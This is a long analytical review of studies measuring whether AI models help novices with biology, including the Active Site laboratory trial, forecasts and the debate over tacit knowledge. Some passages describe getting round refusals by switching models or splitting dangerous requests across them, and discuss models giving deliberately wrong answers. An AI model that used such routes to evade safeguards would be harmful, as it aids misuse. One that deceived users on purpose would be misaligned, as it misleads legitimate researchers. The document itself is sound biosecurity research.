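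The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part of that task. Three of the ten marking criteria covered that section, so the researchers scored people on the other seven. This makes it hard to compare people with models, which had the full instructions. It doesn't explain why the two groups of people did equally well, since both had the same faulty instructions.

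Six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people, who answered 206 different questions between them. Alternating the conditions removes much of the effect of differences in ability, but ten people are too few to show what novices in general would do, however many questions they answer. Most of the ten were staff members, and some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, so ordinary novices might get less out of the same tools. Participants also reported their own novice status, and one control participant's notes on LAB-Bench mention drawing on past laboratory work. If anything, that would have made the measured uplift too small.

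Low motivation, by contrast, could have widened the measured gap. Everyone knew whether they had access to models, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial, and most of the people answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave the control group little reason to cheat by using a chatbot, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a question they found hopeless. A real attacker without a chatbot would presumably try harder, so the true gap may be smaller. It is unlikely to disappear, because it was also large on the coding tasks, where the researchers did assign people at random.

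### The claim about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues' finding that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards is weaker than it sounds. The survey had no question about this. Instead, a language model read the notes that participants had written after their tasks and flagged any that mentioned trouble with refusals or filters. The 89.6% are those whose notes contained no such complaint. Someone who ran into a refusal, switched to another model and forgot to mention it would still be counted in the 89.6%.

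The published percentages also match counts out of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the analysis seems to have counted some people more than once. The same automated reading applied the code "LLM refusal" to notes from 22.1% of the control group, who had no models to use. Either the code means something other than its name suggests or the reading was unreliable.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, so the safeguards could be expected not to get in the way. This is a fair point about much of the material, including the VCT, which omits overtly hazardous questions. But the post goes too far in saying that only Long-Form Virology was likely to trigger a refusal. Claude Opus 4 refused nearly all of SecureBio's questions about high-concern pathogens. Participants who met such a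 refusal could switch to another company's model, as a determined attacker would.

A better criticism in the post is that the study didn't examine how people combined models. Zhang and colleagues justified offering several models partly by arguing that an attacker could split a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces and send each to a different model. Their platform logged every message except those to Deep Research, so they may have the data to see whether anyone switched models after a refusal. That analysis would be far better evidence about safeguards than the participants' notes.

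Zhang and colleagues suggest that models should sometimes give plausible but wrong answers to dangerous requests, because a refusal is easy to recognise and work around. *Novice Uplift?* considers this the study's most useful idea. The participants' overconfidence makes it plausible that a novice would be fooled. But no group of participants received deliberately misleading answers, so the study provides no direct evidence that the method works. Mistaking a harmless question for a dangerous one would also do much more harm than it does with refusals. A biologist who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a false answer may spend a month acting on it.

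### From answers to action

The post's other main objection is that 17% still shows low competence. This is true, and the headline ratio obscures it. Scale AI acknowledges that people would still have to turn what they learned into real-world action. It also argues that risk depends on both what models can do and how well people use them, and the gap between assisted novices and models alone supports that. The models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since scored much higher on the VCT. Novices using the newer models might do better too, but the study can't be used to estimate by how much, because its participants so often failed to benefit from information the models could already provide.

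*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, compares the study with a laboratory trial published the same month, in which models didn't significantly improve novices' chances of completing the physical work. It concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. Both results fit that conclusion, but the evidence on the intellectual side comes from test questions, and novices using a model still got about five in six of them wrong. The commentary is more persuasive when it describes a possibility neither study tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model's help and then pays trained staff or a robotic laboratory to carry it out. Poor bench technique would then be much less of an obstacle, and the quality of the written design would matter more.

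## The Active Site trial of 153 novices in a laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran one of the few early experiments on whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried a common three-day genetic engineering procedure. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, while the other five had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it.

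Those who failed could try once more, which brought the totals to four and three. Laboratory tests then found the intended product in the final samples of three people with ChatGPT and two without. With only five people in each group, gaps like these could be due to luck. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the first attempt would still have favoured it about a quarter of the time. Only a gap of four people would have been statistically significant. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's benefit.

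The pilot was more useful for what the observers saw. In an earlier version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT with video and voice, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but people said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal significance tests don't make sense for such studies, because people and circumstances vary too much, and that researchers should instead record in detail where participants go wrong. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, also supports detailed observation but calls for larger studies as well. Both are necessary, because watching ten people can reveal errors like the nonexistent button but can't show how many more novices succeed because of AI.

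Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because AI can't improve results much if many people succeed without it. A much larger trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met that condition but had a different problem.

### How the trial worked

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use AI models as well. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. Nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques.

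The trial had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three made up the "core" sequence, which stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected for safety. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out which of the supplies in stock they needed, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

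The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests. For the control group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and neither could study the tasks at home. Before the random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI.

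Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples labelled only with an identification number and mixed the two groups' samples together before assessment. The statistician and data analysts also didn't know who had used AI until they had written the analysis. This protects against a common bias, where assessors who expect AI to help give the AI group's borderline samples the benefit of the doubt.

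Hong and colleagues had also pre-registered the trial, recording the main outcome and the planned comparison before it began. They later made two notable changes. They replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, and lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had worked with limited material. They made both changes before anyone knew the groups' results, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour one group. This timing matters more than usual because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. The forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

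### Four finishers against five

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table takes the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the ratios from the full study.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
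|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would turn up about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI is useless. The value is high because the researchers had decided in advance to test only whether AI helped, and the AI group did slightly worse.

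The clearest sign of a benefit from AI was in cell culture. Among everyone who entered the trial, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also analyzed the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (the "per-protocol" set). In this group, 51 of 64 people with AI succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 without it (62.5%), a significant difference (P = 0.025).

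Excluding people after random assignment can bias a trial, for instance if discouraged people leave one group more often than the other. That doesn't seem to have happened here. The per-protocol analysis excludes 13 people with AI and 12 without it, and two of those excluded from each group had succeeded at cell culture. The two analyses therefore show much the same effect, though they fall on either side of the arbitrary threshold for statistical significance.

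A better reason for caution is that the researchers tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. With four independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by four would lower it to 1.25%, and neither cell-culture result meets that standard. But people with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and typically needed fewer attempts. These measures come from the same people doing the same task, so they aren't independent confirmation, but they are more consistent with a real benefit than with chance. AI probably helped with cell culture, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

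Even in cell culture, access to AI did not clearly matter more than ability. Most participants took a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the trial, and those who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture. Participants with access to AI had about 1.8 times the odds of those without it, calculated from the raw counts.

### The pooled estimate and the steps along the way

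Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's ability, and uses the result for each task to inform the estimates for the others. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at least a little.

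For the core sequence itself, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Only nine participants finished the sequence, which provides very little data, so the estimate depends mainly on the individual tasks, which had many more successes. By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper limit for the raw comparison of four finishers with five.

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It also draws heavily on micropipetting and cell culture, which account for most of the successes, and ratios can't rise far on easy tasks. When 78% of the control group succeeds, even an AI group that always succeeded would do only about 1.3 times as well. The model is also partly based on the assumption that help with an easy task carries over to a hard one. The figure of 1.42 fairly summarizes which way the results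 lean, but nobody measured it directly.

*From Protocol to Pipette* describes the 1.42 as an improvement in step-by-step progress, but it is an estimate for completing a whole task. Hong and colleagues measured progress separately by dividing the tasks other than micropipetting into 22 steps. For every step except the final completion of molecular cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached it. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

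The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. Suppose 60 people with AI and 50 without it start a task, and half of each group drops out at every step. The AI group then leads 30 to 25 after one step and 15 to about 12 after two, even though AI only got more people to start. In the trial, people with AI were more likely to start tasks. The trial also had one pre-registered milestone partway through each task. The AI group did better on three of the four and almost the same on virus production, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

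Getting started may still help a person who has more than eight weeks. The results for individual steps are the trial's best evidence that AI removed early obstacles, but they are weaker evidence that it helped people through the later ones.

### What participants thought of AI and YouTube

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with AI ranked it above any single model. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that video may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does. But people with AI could split their answers among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the ranking doesn't show that they found YouTube more useful than AI as a whole. This group also used AI more than any single website.

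Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it was helping them less. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks. It fits the account of Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But opinions are a poor measure of benefit, since the AI users did better at cell culture despite their disappointment.

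### Why the trial could not settle the question

Finishing the core sequence requires success at all three of its tasks. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, the chance of finishing would be the product of the three success rates. For the control group that is 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118, or 1.2%, which is about one person in 76. For the AI group it is 0.688 × 0.156 × 0.182, or 2.0%, which is between one and two people in 77.

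More people finished than that because someone careful enough to succeed at one task was more likely to succeed at the next, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Still, no group could have more finishers than the number of people who succeeded at its hardest task, which was nine for virus production in the control group and 12 for cloning in the AI group.

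The benefit of AI multiplies in the same way. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, finishing all three would become 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely. Modest help at every step could therefore have a large effect over a long project, but a trial can detect this combined effect only if enough people reach the end.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more to finish, with 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group doing so. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the difference was that large. They assumed that AI would help most with cloning, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%, and hardly at all with cell culture, from 53% to 58%. The results were close to the reverse. The estimate for cell culture without AI was nearly right, but only 18% of the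 control group managed cloning, and people with AI did no better.

With so few finishers, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. A success rate of 6.6% means odds of 0.066 / 0.934, or about 0.071. Doubling those odds gives a success rate of 12.4%, or 9 or 10 finishers with AI instead of 5. If AI had that effect, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result (its power). Tripling the odds gives a success rate of 17.5%, or 13 or 14 finishers, and raises the power to 73%.

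With five finishers in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. Even ten, twice as many as in the control group, would not have been enough. Only 12 people in the AI group managed cloning, so the result could not have been significant however well they did at everything else. Detecting a doubling of the odds with 90% power would take roughly 430 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages.

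A task that almost nobody in the control group can finish is a good test only if AI makes a nearly impossible job feasible. In that case, a result such as 30 successes against 2 would be unmistakable. If AI only helps somewhat, there are too few successes in either group to compare.

"No significant effect" is therefore a much weaker finding than "no effect". The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the number of finishers by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. But the trial provided evidence against large effects. In percentage points, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 15 or 20 points from the models of mid-2025, used by novices in these conditions, is very unlikely. The interval for the ratio also ends below the multiples of 2.8 and 5 that Anthropic had set for its trial of written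 attack plans, although scores on a plan and finished laboratory work are not strictly comparable.

### What forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before they knew the results. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table shows the median forecasts beside the trial's plan and the result. The gains come from subtracting the medians, and the ratios from dividing them.

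| | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| The trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

All three groups' median forecasts were too high. The superforecasters were closest, followed by the biosecurity experts. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The order of the three groups seems fairly reliable, but the size of the gaps is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

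The forecasts for the AI group were far too high. If each person with AI had a 27% chance of finishing, about 21 would be expected to finish, and the odds against four or fewer finishing would be around a million to one. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, a result that low would occur only about 4 times in 1,000.

Much of that error, however, came from overestimating novices in general. The predicted gains all exceed 6.9 points, the top of the trial's interval, but the predicted ratios are all below 2.62, so the trial's results don't rule those out. The virologists' ratio of 1.33 almost exactly matches the pooled estimate for the core sequence, although their predictions of the success rates were the least accurate. The predictions were therefore much further off on how many novices would succeed with AI than on how many times more likely AI made success.

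Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a sensible response to a trial with such wide intervals. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%.

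### Which way the limitations push

Active Site gave the novices a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Someone starting with neither would succeed less often, so the trial's success rates overstate how often a real project would succeed from start to finish. The measured benefit of AI is probably too low, because models might also help people find suppliers and set up a laboratory, which the trial didn't test. But if the main difficulty is getting materials, and advice can't solve it, help at the bench would lead to fewer finished projects than the trial suggests.

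Separating the tasks also raised the success rates, because participants didn't have to carry the product of one task into the next, where an unnoticed early mistake could ruin later work. The cloning was also simpler than it often is in practice. Linking the tasks could increase AI's benefit, since small gains could multiply over more steps, or reduce it, since wrong advice would have more chances to do damage.

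Four hours of general AI training is short, and it probably made the measured benefit too small, because more skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues report that people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit from practice. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

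Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, notes in a post for METR (2026) that 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out what had gone wrong. If so, this too made the benefit look smaller than it could have been. The evidence for this is thin, because people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The 40% figure may also be too high, because missing data kept Claude out of the count.

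Some features of the trial probably exaggerated the benefit of AI. Neither group could email an expert or ask questions on a forum, as people without AI normally can, but the AI group could ask a model instead. Those models also had no safety classifiers, so users of the ordinary products might have received less help on anything that looked dangerous. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, which would have slightly narrowed the gap between the groups, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

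The effect of the eight-week limit is harder to judge. More time would have raised the success rates in both groups. It might have narrowed the gap in cell culture, where people with AI were partly just faster, but it might also have let them finish other tasks on which they had an early lead. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and a determined attacker might persist longer. An attacker might also have more training than these novices, and the trial can't show how much AI would help such a person.

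The trial's most important limitation today is probably the age of its models, which makes its estimate too low for current systems. Newer models score higher on biology tests, and some of the wrong advice that held participants back may be fixable. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that incorrect advice was frequent in the trial's transcripts, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Righetti adds that outside developers can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model, so a trial run soon after the model's release would miss them. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about repeating the trial with newer models, the median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. That would be a slow improvement, and most forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks.

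## What the transcripts showed, and how often a trial must be repeated

In the Active Site trial, 60 of the 77 participants with AI asked for materials for the cloning task, and 56 of those asked for the right ones, but only 12 participants completed the task. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, reported that nearly half of those 56 had ended up working from a plan that could not have succeeded. In the original analysis, people had seemed to plan well and then fail in the laboratory.

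### Which materials people really used

Rodriguez and colleagues rebuilt participants' timelines from the study's metadata, read their conversations with AI models and checked their laboratory notebooks. The researchers concentrated on a step done entirely at a computer, in which participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA to combine for each of two products, and how to join them. They picked this step because everything afterwards depended on it and because the notebooks made participants' choices easy to check. They also expected models to get it right if people gave them enough context.

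The original study counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces. But many people had also asked for other pieces, so they could still have used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt, before they gave up or the eight weeks ran out.

| Stage | People left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to AI | 77 | |
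| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never asked for materials, 31 made a final attempt that could not have worked however skilled they were, and 17 had a workable plan but still didn't get the right result. Bad plans therefore accounted for almost twice as many failures as bad laboratory work.

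The success rate at the bench rises from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%) because the recoding removes 27 people whose plans were wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%", since nobody knows how the others would have done with a correct plan. People with correct plans were probably more careful or better informed than the others, which would have helped them at the bench too. With only 29 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

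If the 31 people with bad plans had succeeded 41% of the time with good ones, the AI group would have had about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77 (32%). At half that success rate, the total would have been about 18 (23%). In the control group, 14 of 76 people succeeded (18%). Better plans might therefore have given people with AI a large advantage at cloning, or a small one that a trial of this size would probably have missed.

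Counting only the last attempt could distort the result in either direction. A person might have started with the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the pieces and switched to others. The recoding would count that as a planning failure. Another person might have found the right pieces in the final week, had time for only one try, and been counted as lacking skill.

These counts also cover only the people with AI. Comparing their planning with that of people who had only the internet would require recoding the control group's notebooks in the same way. If the control group made just as many planning errors, the models didn't help with this step, and if it made fewer, the models made planning worse.

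Better advice on this step alone would probably not have changed the trial's main result. Finishing all three core tasks also required success at virus production, which 14 people in the AI group achieved. The AI group needed 13 finishers for a statistically significant lead over the control group, which had five, so at least 13 of those 14 people would also have had to succeed at cloning.

### How newer models handle the same step

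Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly worded questions. In an invented example, a user asks "Which pieces do I need?" without describing the product or listing the pieces to choose from. A good adviser would ask for the missing information instead of guessing.

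The finding about wording is probably the more important of the two. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices got much less out of models than the models could do alone, partly because the novices couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model can handle vague questions, its users need less skill, so novices should be able to use more of its ability. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

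That is a reasonable prediction, but a participant may ignore a correct answer or never ask the question. A better first answer would also change everything the person asks next, so we can't tell from old conversations how a new one would end. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose a step where they expected models to be especially useful. A model's progress at choosing DNA pieces on a computer is weak evidence that it can help someone notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy.

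### Is the barrier skill or bad advice?

People were arguing about tacit knowledge in biosecurity before chatbots could answer questions about virology. Revill and Jefferson (2023) describe how information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it, and complain that people define the concept inconsistently. Some people took the Active Site result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the barrier, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

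Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, and that these skills include muscle memory and sense memory, which reading cannot supply. In a later essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera cites the trial in support and points out that the trial's workflow covered only a fraction of what a weapon would require.

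Olvera's main argument is that AI help with a few steps of a long project leaves its chance of success very low. A project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that AI helps with only a few steps and that people get one try at each. If AI raised the chance at all seven steps from 50% to 70%, the project would succeed about 8% of the time, roughly ten times as often. If people instead had three tries at each step, with a 50% chance per try, each step would work 87.5% of the time and the whole project would succeed 39% of the time.

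Olvera's answer to the point about retries is the strongest part of the essay. Biological materials spoil, equipment drifts or breaks, and someone working in secret can't safely call a repair technician or ask a colleague what looks wrong. The Active Site participants faced few of these obstacles in their stocked laboratory. But most of the obstacles have nothing to do with tacit knowledge, so they don't show that a lack of skill held the participants back.

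Seven SecureBio scientists argue the opposite in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026). They say that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ enormously in how hard they are to learn. The table gives their estimates.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
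| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. A passage quoted by Turner (2026), in *October 2026 links*, goes further, estimating that people can learn the techniques for producing viruses in days and become competent within a few weeks. The passage explicitly does not claim that anyone with basic laboratory skills is ready to develop a weapon.

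The trial supports the first row of the table. About four in five novices in both groups passed the pipetting task, although Olvera quotes a description of pipetting as "mystical, if not lightly feared" by bench scientists. The task may have been simpler than the delicate work Olvera has in mind, but most beginners could learn it without a teacher.

The estimate for virus production fits the trial much less well. Participants had up to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and only 12% of the control group and 18% of the AI group succeeded at that task. This shows that few beginners can produce the virus in that time by themselves. It doesn't refute an estimate for someone who practises one technique with good instructions, because participants had to divide their time among five tasks and find their own methods.

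Jia and colleagues also point to the number of people who already have these skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems. Those figures are good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of these students had teachers, and Olvera's point is that a lone novice lacks a mentor. The figures would be more relevant to the worry that a biology graduate with basic training might use AI for the parts a degree doesn't cover.

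Both sides appeal to history but draw opposite conclusions. Olvera notes that the teams that developed weapons in the past had decades of experience and institutional support. Jia and colleagues argue that a lack of laboratory skills was not what stopped the novices who tried. Both could be right, since Olvera is describing programmes that made progress, and Jia and colleagues are describing amateurs who did not. There have been few attempts of either kind, and none involved current AI models.

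The recoded trial data partly support each side. Wrong plans ended 31 people's final attempts at cloning, so a lack of skill can't explain all the failures. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, which is hard to explain by a wrong choice of pieces or method. Some of those 17 may have received bad advice about later steps, so they don't all count as evidence that skill was the barrier. Nelly Mak worked on both the reanalysis and the SecureBio essay, so the two shouldn't count as independent support for the same view.

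A better-designed trial could separate the two explanations by comparing three groups of novices, one with only the internet, one with a current AI model, and one with a correct plan written by an expert and no AI. If the people with the expert's plan still failed in the lab, the barrier would be skill. If they did much better than the internet group, the barrier would be a lack of good advice, and the AI group's results would show how much of that advice the model could supply. A fourth group that could text an expert about their problems would test how much of an expert's know-how can be conveyed in words.

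If good advice raised success at cloning from 18% to 32%, as in the optimistic calculation above, such a trial would need roughly 200 people in each group to have a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. With three groups, that is about 600 people, nearly four times as many as Active Site recruited.

A cheaper first step would be to recode the control group's notebooks and extend the analysis to the other tasks. Choosing DNA pieces is an intellectual problem, so bad advice was most likely to appear there. Cell culture and virus production involve more physical work. If wrong advice also explained most of the failures in those tasks, it would seriously weaken the argument from skill.

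### Four new models in eight weeks

Even a trial that settled the dispute would settle it only for the models it tested. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. Releases have not slowed since. Zvi lists five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *AI #195*, a late 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter.

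In his post for METR, Luca Righetti describes this as a mismatch between research and commercial schedules. Developers typically release a model a few days or weeks after finishing it, but a careful trial takes many weeks. He thinks delaying every release for a trial would be impractical, so he proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later, each covering several models. Developers would still use benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would check what the benchmark scores mean.

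In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 50% on a benchmark raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points in a January trial, and a model that scores 65% raises it by 12 points in a July trial. With these results, a developer whose new model scores 58% in October has some basis for expecting a gain between 2 and 12 points, which would be very hard to estimate from the benchmark score alone.

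The method needs an unsaturated benchmark, because if both models scored 97%, the developer could not use the scores to tell them apart in October. Testers would therefore still need harder question sets even with regular trials. The trials would make those sets more useful by providing results to compare the scores with.

A bigger difficulty is that trials of this size are too imprecise to track change from one half-year to the next. If a second trial were only as precise as Active Site's, the uplift measured in the two trials would have to differ by about 12 points before anyone could be confident that it had changed. The rise from 2 points to 12 in the invented example would be within the margin of error.

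Researchers could detect a change sooner with the same number of people by measuring individual tasks, which produce more successes than the whole sequence. They could also combine control groups from several trials, since people with only the internet should perform about equally well in each. This would require the same tasks and similar recruits each time, and it would become less reliable as AI-written text spread across the web. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti also suggests a continuous trial in which new participants keep joining and researchers track their performance as new models come out.

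Even an imprecise trial can change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a summary of the survey by Parry and colleagues, reports that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. Righetti thinks the trial's measurement of what novices can do without AI was valuable in itself, because experts had disagreed so much about it. With that baseline, people would have a better idea of what a 15-point gain in a later trial meant.

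### What a trial costs, and who could run one

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to trials, because a developer can run an existing benchmark on each new model for very little money, while every trial needs new participants. Righetti replies that models now outscore the experts on most benchmarks within months, so developers soon have to pay for new benchmarks.

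A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing would need about 860 people and, at the same cost per person, would cost $10.7 million. The true figure would probably be lower, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. Righetti also says it is easy to let participants use one more model once they have joined. But comparing two models with each other requires recruiting more people, because each model needs a separate group.

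Righetti thinks the real shortage is staff, especially people who are good at running complicated operations. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 people before the eight weeks began. If every trial took that long, running two a year would require at least two teams, and probably three. Righetti expects later trials to go faster because the first team has worked out how to run one.

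Analyzing the transcripts also takes skilled people. Righetti asks how anyone can search hundreds of pages of conversation for the places where a model gave wrong advice. The reanalysis came out more than 14 months after the last participant left the laboratory. At two trials a year, the next two would have finished before anyone knew why people failed in the first. Faster transcript analysis might therefore be worth more than a third trial each year.

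Money for such work is easier to find than it was. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. By the end of October 2026, the UK had announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's two purposes is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. A trial on Active Site's scale would use less than 2% of the public money, though the lab may not spend it this way.

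Some of the expertise exists outside Active Site. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs tests of how much AI helps people with biological and chemical laboratory work, took part in interviews for a RAND-led study of how researchers run uplift trials. Active Site was recruiting when Righetti wrote. He wanted it to expand into other kinds of trial, including studies of expert teams, which he expects to be substantially harder.

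### Models that nobody can recall

Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows that the model helps novices more than expected. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says this reasoning fails if nobody can withdraw the model, the possible harm in the meantime is too great, or the next trial is too far away.

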